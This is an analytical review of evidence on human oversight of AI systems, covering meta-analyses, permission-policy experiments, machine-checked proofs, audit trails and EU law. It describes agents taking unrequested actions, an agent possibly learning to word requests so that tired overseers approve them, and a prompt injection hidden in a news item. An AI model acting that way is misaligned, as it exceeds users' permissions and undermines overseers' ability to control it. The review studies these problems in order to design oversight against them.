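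Many papers on readable systems don't test people. Scaraggi and colleagues argue that neuro-symbolic methods can substantially improve collaboration between people and AI, and support this with two illustrative designs. In *Scheduling That Speaks*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) present a method that learns programs for assigning factory jobs to machines, and they call the programs human-readable and editable. Their example program has two conditions. Each multiplies five quantities, such as the share of free machines, by learned numbers and checks whether the total is above zero. At the maximum depth of four, a program could have 15 such conditions. They concede that large programs are hard to understand and that studies with people would be a valuable next step. So far, they have shown that ChatGPT-4.1 can explain the example program. In the apartment experiments, people struggled most with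 a visible formula that was a single sum of eight features.

### When people make the result worse

People who can override a system can also do so wrongly. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers; one experiment can contain several comparisons. (Scaraggi and colleagues cite these as 370 experiments.) Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems, the person made the final decision.

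The analysis expresses differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

The result depended on who was better at the task. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI (g = −0.54). One of the pooled studies shows both patterns with the same interface:

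| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment. Adding an explanation of the AI's output made no significant difference.

In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) automated the analysis and restricted it to generative AI, reporting 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Much as in the earlier analysis, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 effect sizes allow the second comparison. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each step.

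In the update, studies with explanations found larger gains over people working alone. The finding is exploratory, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those studies could account for it. It also doesn't show that people caught more errors, because following a superior AI more often would also improve their results. Results were also better on both comparisons when people and AI handled different subtasks. The update excludes rule-based aids, so it provides little direct evidence about readable rules.

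As models improve, fewer tasks will resemble the bird pictures and more will resemble the hotel reviews, so a person who can veto every decision will lower average accuracy more often. A company may still want that person there to catch the rare mistake that does more harm than all the others combined but barely affects average accuracy. Even so, it has a strong reason to choose carefully which decisions that person reviews.

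### What an overseer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes doing a task from overseeing it. A radiologist who reads a scan with an AI tool belongs to the task layer, and a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses belongs to the oversight layer. By this distinction, most of the experiments above studied users. The dermatologists were making the diagnosis themselves rather than overseeing a system that made it.

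An overseer needs enough understanding to see when she should act and enough control to do so. Readable rules help with understanding, but much else depends on the organisation. If the shop allows her thirty seconds per refund, she will probably check the sum and skip the message. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

They also distinguish three goals for the overseer, each harder than the one before: only taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and correcting those errors while leaving good decisions alone, well enough that she and the system together outperform either one alone. The meta-analyses show that people seldom achieve the third. Some oversight, however, covers many cases at once. When the shop's manager compares past refunds under two versions of the rules, she has many examples and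 time to study them, because no customer is waiting. Readable rules may be more useful to her than to the approver, but none of these trials tested that kind of work.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that overseeing AI agents erodes the attention and skill it requires. People who approve one request after another stop reading them closely, and those who no longer do the work themselves lose the knowledge needed to judge it. If developers then train the agent on those approvals, it may learn to write requests that tired people accept.

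Mitchell and colleagues see better explanations as only part of the remedy, because a reader needs attention and skill to use them. They also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and overseers who don't profit from approving requests. One of their proposals would suit the refund assistant well. The shop could occasionally plant a request with a wrong fact in the approver's queue and, if she misses it, give her a break or change the display. They acknowledge that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance. Much of the evidence in their position paper comes from people who used AI for their own writing or programming, and they don't test whether the proposed measures work together.

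### Sending people only the unresolved cases

Supporters of formal checks can reply that nobody has to read everything, because people can leave the clear cases to the rules and focus on the rest. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) make a philosophical case for a similar arrangement in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They imagine a research leader whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. She would gain nothing from the agent if she had to approve every reply, so she decides in advance what rules it must follow and when it must consult her. Later, she inspects the record and revises the rules.

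Baum and colleagues name four places where oversight through rules can fail. In specification, the overseer may leave something out of the rules. In translation, the system may receive the rules in a distorted form. In compliance, the agent may break them, and in inspection, the overseer may overlook the problem afterwards. A check in ordinary code works well against compliance failures but does much less about the other three.

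*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes close to testing the reply. Its 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. A second group had a model review the actions automatically. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

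The rules reduced interruptions from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but once Yan counted the time people spent setting the rules, the total saving was no longer reliable. The rules group also blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who judged every action (95 per cent interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the automatic review. About 60 per cent of the unwanted actions went through.

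Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the system still asked them about most unwanted actions. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, participants had approved 133 by hand, and 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The rules group also approved unwanted actions at a higher rate than the other groups did. Yan can't say why, because the three designs differed in several ways at once. People may relax once they have written a rule, but the experiment didn't test this separately.

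This is evidence against one version of the reply, in which untrained users write the rules and leave most questions open. It is weaker evidence against checks that settle a case for good without a human decision, such as code that compares a ticket's owner with the logged-in customer and blocks a mismatch. A shop writing its own rules can also make them firmer than someone configuring an agent for the first time would.

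Matching actions to rules would be harder outside the laboratory. Yan fixed in advance which rule covered which action, but a real system would need a model to decide. In a separate test on 100 tools, chosen to include difficult ones, a language model agreed with human annotators about a tool's main action 90 per cent of the time. A tool that deletes files could end up under the rule for reading them if the model misclassified it.

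The reply also depends on the unresolved cases being few and containing the errors. They may not be few. In one test, the Automated Reasoning checks withheld approval from about 85 per cent of valid answers. The errors may also lie elsewhere, because a rule can select cases only by something it can test. The refund assistant selects by amount. If one request in ten is above 200 euros and errors are equally common at every amount, the approver sees about 10 of the 96 faulty requests in every thousand. Even if she catches all 10, the other 86 go through unreviewed. The shop could lower that number by also sending her the requests where the language model's answer for the condition changes when it reads the message twice. To learn how many errors remain, the shop would have to mix a random sample of the small refunds into her queue.

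## Evidence from systems in use, audits and law

Independent observation of neuro-symbolic components in everyday use is rare. Few organisations publish the kind of evidence the shop would collect if it kept checking a random sample of its small refunds. Outsiders have repeated the checks on one very large mathematical proof. Most of the remaining evidence comes from the people who built or designed the system, or from tests on past cases and sample data.

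| Item | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis | observed use, repeated by outsiders |
| Security proofs for 123 software libraries | company statement |
| Verified language for access rules | statement by the proof checker's developers |
| Mobileye's safety rules for cars | company proposal |
| Comparison of the evidence four kinds of system leave | analysis, with a small pilot |
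| Check of welfare decisions against the law | pilot on past cases |
| Shared specifications for agents (CARMA) | proposal with an unfinished prototype |

### Machine-checked proofs

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with the company's AI, Claude. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Only a computer can check a proof of this length that thoroughly.

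The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles, which dozens of people confirmed on their own machines.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two programs compared them.
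4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Programs did most of the work on the last three. The first needed people who know both Lean and number theory, and they could do it because the statement is short. The statement is that if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes and that one independent checker finished checking it in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads.

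The statement also came from other people. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported on it more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody had adjusted it to make the proof easier. The shop lacks this protection if one language model writes both its refund rules and the translations that a solver compares with them.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, shows how easily a short statement can be mistranslated. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if *n* is 3 or more. A careless translator may write this for Lean's natural numbers, which include 0. The formula then looks right but is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No one could prove the false statement, so this mistake would be noticed, unlike a mistranslation that is true but weaker than intended.

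Some of the Lean files that OpenAI released in October 2026 don't state the main theorem of the paper they accompany. Xena counts about 38 such cases among 290 theorems with Lean code, or about one in eight. OpenAI never claimed that the code stated the main theorem in these cases. One paper proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean file covers only a corollary. The presence of Lean code therefore doesn't show that a computer has checked a paper's main result.

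Statements can also be too long to read with confidence. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the theorem's most irregular cases. The best evidence that these definitions are correct is that the proof works.

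Lean's own checker has had a bug that threatened its soundness, which is one reason for using several checkers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to occur in another. Two of the checkers also come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. The community ran the checks on an exported copy that couldn't execute anything, in case the original files contained malicious code.

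As a result, the proof is checkable but not readable. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understood it yet. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge wrote that he was presenting the argument before mastering the mathematics around it. A version of 76,000 lines followed on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed that it passed his computer checks too. This version is still very long, but much closer to something specialists could study.

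Overseers face a harder version of the same task with software. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it found. Such work used to be extremely slow. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years. One of the new proofs shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error, as long as they run as a single thread and the input stays below a set size.

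A valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be enough to establish that it is true, but proving some properties of a piece of software doesn't establish that it behaves as it should. For example, a library with no memory errors can still send a customer's password to the wrong address. Someone has to read the list of proved properties and look for omissions, like the missing temperature requirement in the water tank's specification.

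Machine-checked components also control access to computer systems. The Lean project's website describes how AWS verifies Cedar, its language for writing access rules. Engineers write a model of Cedar in Lean, prove security properties of the model, and run the model and the real code on the same inputs to check that they agree. Because this last step is a test, there remains a small chance that the code differs from the model on untested inputs. Cedar's users can read their own rules, and they rely on the proof only for the software that applies them.

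### Safety rules in cars

Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed explicit safety rules for automated cars in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua. They argue that road tests alone can't show that a car is safe enough. To demonstrate a rate of one death per billion hours of driving, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and might have to start again after each change to the software. They instead propose rules that constrain the car's movements and whose consequences engineers can prove. Learned perception supplies the positions and speeds of other vehicles.

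One rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind and *w* is the speed of the car in front. The car behind may take a time ρ to respond, and may accelerate at the rate *a* during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the car in front brakes at a rate of at most *B*. If the calculated distance is negative, the rule uses 0.

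Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared. The distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If the designers assume that their car will always brake at *b* = 6 instead of 4, the distance falls to 22 metres. A regulator can see that this assumption nearly halved the distance and ask whether it holds on a wet road. She couldn't find a number like *b* in a neural network that had learned following distances from human drivers.

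The guarantee has the same weakness as the shields. If the network doesn't detect a lorry, the rule has no distance to check, and if the car ahead brakes harder than *B*, the gap may be too short. The 2017 paper presents a mathematical argument and no crash data. A company's crash rate alone wouldn't show how well the rules work, because it also depends on the cameras, the maps, the roads and any human driver. To measure the rules' effect, investigators would need logs of when a rule changed the car's behaviour and how far the perceived distances were from the true ones.

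### What investigators can reconstruct after a failure

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) compares the evidence that four kinds of system leave. The ratings are based on analysis of the designs, and Solozobov did not observe any investigations. In the table, "yes" means that the design produces the evidence by itself, "partly" means that someone has to add logging or another tool, and "no" means that investigators cannot get the evidence.

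| Evidence | Rules only | Rules and a learned model | Learned model with human review | Agents that delegate to agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information available at the time | yes | partly | partly | partly |
| Logic of the decision | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Where the line between outcomes lay | yes | yes | partly | no |
| Signs of the decision's quality | yes | partly | partly | no |
| Overrides and referrals to people | yes | yes | partly | no |
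| Reliable order of events | partly | partly | partly | partly |
| Share of "yes" | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

The refund assistant belongs in the second column. Its advantage over a learned model comes from its rules, which set explicit limits, such as 200 euros, and record why a case went to a person. Counting "partly" as half changes the scores to 0.92, 0.75, 0.58 and 0.17 but not their order.

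Solozobov gives the learned model a "yes" for logic because engineers can store the weights and run the same input again to get the same output, so they can repeat the decision without understanding it. The last column covers only systems in which a model splits up a task and delegates the parts to other agents, and it describes them without additions. Adding a guard such as LeanGuard, which records the facts and failed rules behind each refusal, would give investigators part of the missing evidence. The record would not show why the agent attempted the call.

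Even a complete record can fail to reveal an error. Solozobov describes a payment that should get a fraud score of 0.85 but gets 0.62, because the customer's recent transactions haven't reached the database. The score is below the threshold for human review, so the payment goes through. The record correctly shows what the system received, and it looks just like the record of a harmless payment.

Complaints reveal only some of these errors. A customer who gets 240 euros instead of 300 for faulty headphones will probably write to the shop, but one who gets 300 for opened headphones probably won't. If the shop investigates only complaints, it will find the mistakes that hurt customers and miss most of those that cost it money. In welfare, the missed mistakes can be the ones that hurt claimants, since Solozobov notes that people who are wrongly refused may have no practical means of appeal.

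Tests of these ideas have only begun. In a pilot study, *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, Solozobov (2026) examined sample traces in six vendors' formats and found that the evidence investigators could recover varied by format. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) describes the pilot's limits: a single annotator, one example per combination, no statistical tests and no traces from systems in use. A related method, the *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026), relies mainly on 140 artificial scenarios. A company choosing between vendors could ask for a sample trace and try to reconstruct a decision from it, but it shouldn't treat the four scores as measured rates.

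### Checking welfare decisions against the law

People who lose a benefit usually see only a letter. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) therefore describes a method for checking the explanation in the letter rather than the system that made the decision. The method works the same way whether a caseworker, a set of rules or a neural network decided. The prototype covers CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme.

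OpenAI's o1 language model translates each regulation into a formal rule and stores it with its legal citation. It then translates the agency's explanation into the same vocabulary. A solver checks whether the explanation, the facts and the outcome are consistent with the rules. If they aren't, the solver returns a small set of conflicting provisions that a lawyer can look up.

In one case, San Diego County ended a man's benefits because his income was too high. He lived alone and had 2,678.41 dollars a month, of which 728.11 dollars was earnings and 1,950.30 dollars was unemployment benefits. The prototype compared this total with a limit of 2,082 dollars, which applies to households with a special status, and found the explanation consistent. The county had used the ordinary limit of 1,354 dollars. His income exceeded both limits, so the difference didn't matter here, but for someone with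 1,700 dollars the choice of limit would decide whether the explanation was lawful.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla tested 50 cases from public records of appeal hearings, each in its original form and again with the outcome reversed, so that, for example, an explanation about excessive income accompanied an approval. Judging by the scores for the five categories of case, the solver classified 98 of the 100 versions correctly. It did less well at identifying the provisions involved, with F1 scores from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship.

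The reversed cases are much easier to detect than real mistakes. Any reader would notice a letter that approves benefits because the applicant earns too much. A real unlawful letter is more likely to apply the wrong limit or leave out a condition, and the test contains no set of such letters. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla write that their method reveals violations in explanations that seem reasonable to people, but they tested it only on violations they had created by reversing outcomes.

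Consistency is also a low standard. If a letter said someone's benefits were ending because she had missed an appointment, and no rule mentioned appointments, the solver would apparently accept the explanation because no rule contradicted it. Automated Reasoning checks would label such a conclusion "satisfiable" and not approve it. An agency that wants to know whether the law supports a refusal would need this stricter test.

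The prototype has not been tried in an agency. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that it can't capture discretion or vague legal standards, and that a conflict may have several equally small explanations, so the provisions the prototype names are only a starting point for a lawyer. They also leave open whether an appeal body would accept its output. The citations may be the most useful part for claimants, who can check them without trusting the solver.

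### Shared specifications and CARMA

Companies often write their agents' rules separately for each product and scatter them among instructions, access controls and test programs. Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, propose keeping them in one specification with an owner and version numbers. This specification would set which actions are blocked, what evaluators test and when a person is called in. After an incident, investigators could look up which version was in force and who had approved it.

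Their prototype, CARMA, is for agents that load data into a company's data warehouse. One of its rules might be that every customer has exactly one current record. This suits a formal specification well, because a program can count the records before it accepts a change. The state of the prototype varies by component:

| Aim | State |
|---|---|
| Specialists in the field can write the rules | implemented |
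| Each decision is linked to a version of the rules | implemented |
| Changes need approval from a named authority | implemented |
| A compiler detects conflicts between specifications | in progress |
| Rules hold against a hostile agent | in progress |
| Terms mean the same thing in different systems | partial, one field only |

Kumar and Jha have not validated any of these components empirically. The two still in progress matter most for the claim that separate teams can combine their rules safely. Kumar and Jha plan a first full release within a year of the paper and a separate study of its performance.

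Kumar and Jha's main example also shows a problem that shared infrastructure can't solve. An assistant at a financial firm summarises a news item in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to recommend a money transfer. They suggest a rule, which they call enforceable, that news may inform a summary but may not lead to recommendations for action. But deciding whether a sentence such as "clients are moving their money now" counts as a recommendation takes judgement, as does deciding whether an airline passenger has asked for compensation. Ordinary code could enforce a narrower ban on adding bank details from a news item.

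### The EU AI Act

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include tools for recruitment and for deciding who gets public benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, and companies must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions that affect them.

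These duties do not apply yet, so there is no record of how authorities enforce them. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The refund assistant would probably not be subject to them even then. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) sort agents by what they do and whom they affect. For a customer-service agent that pays refunds, they list data-protection law and the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI. Such an agent would count as high-risk if it became part of decisions about credit or insurance. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk from the start, even if its technical design is the same.

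The Act doesn't define "agent", and its definition of an AI system deliberately avoids naming particular designs. Chains of agents fit its duties poorly for several reasons:

- **Several companies share the work.** One may supply the language model, another the agent and a third the tools. Nannini and colleagues point out that the model and the agent are separate objects in law, with different duties for their providers. A log held by one company may cover only part of a decision.
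- **Behaviour changes during use.** An agent with a memory can come to act differently without an update. The Act distinguishes changes that the provider planned for from a "substantial modification", which can trigger a new assessment, but it is hard to say when gradual drift crosses that line. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.
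- **Decisions have no single moment.** A person can approve a refund before payment. If ten agents each make a small choice, there may be no point at which she could judge the whole.

In early 2026 the EU's AI Office had not yet published any guidance specifically on agents, and its help service called its views on them "only preliminary". Most of the technical standards that will translate the AI Act into detailed requirements were also still drafts.

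No provision described here favours symbolic methods. A provider may meet Article 14 with readable rules, another kind of explanation or a well-designed screen. Article 12 requires a record of events, which need not include the rule behind each one. The Act's definition of AI covers systems that reason from encoded knowledge, and its introductory text excludes only those that run on rules defined solely by people. The shop's three refund rules might fall outside the Act if they ran by themselves, but the Act covers the whole assistant once a language model is added to read the messages.

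Some duties may still be easier to meet with explicit rules. Nannini and colleagues expect that security requirements for agents will have to address where a system limits its own permissions, and they treat limits outside the language model as a central issue. Guardrails in ordinary code are one way to provide such limits.

### What AI Forge asks of researchers

The United States has included interpretability in a research programme for national security. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) is the guide for university teams that want to take part. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs the programme with the National Science Foundation and the government's centre for AI standards. The guide sets five challenges in interpretability:

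1. Find which mechanisms inside a model cause its decisions, well enough to predict its behaviour under stress.
2. Trace failures that appear only after a long series of interactions, without access to the model's interior.
3. Automate explanations for different users, and keep verifying them.
4. Make an agent's goals, plans, tool use and memory traceable.
5. Evaluate scientific work by AI systems that surpass human experts.

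The third challenge includes a warning about fluent explanations that don't match what the model did. For the fifth, DARPA wants methods that can assess proofs, code and looser scientific judgements.

None of the five challenges mentions neuro-symbolic methods. Yang presents these methods as an answer to the programme, particularly to its call for auditable agents, but other researchers could answer it with better tools for looking inside ordinary neural networks. The part of the guide on controlling AI supports work both inside and outside the model. It calls for improvements inside the model that go beyond "external wrappers and brittle system-level guardrails". It also calls for provably secure containment and suggests requiring approval only for high-stakes actions, as the shop does for refunds above 200 euros.

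DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months, so researchers who design a method around the current list may find that it has changed. An outline on the programme's GovSignals website already lists a fourth research area, AI assurance, and only two interpretability challenges: predicting failures as they emerge and finding their causes. A readable trace would help find the cause only where the mistake came from the rules rather than the network.
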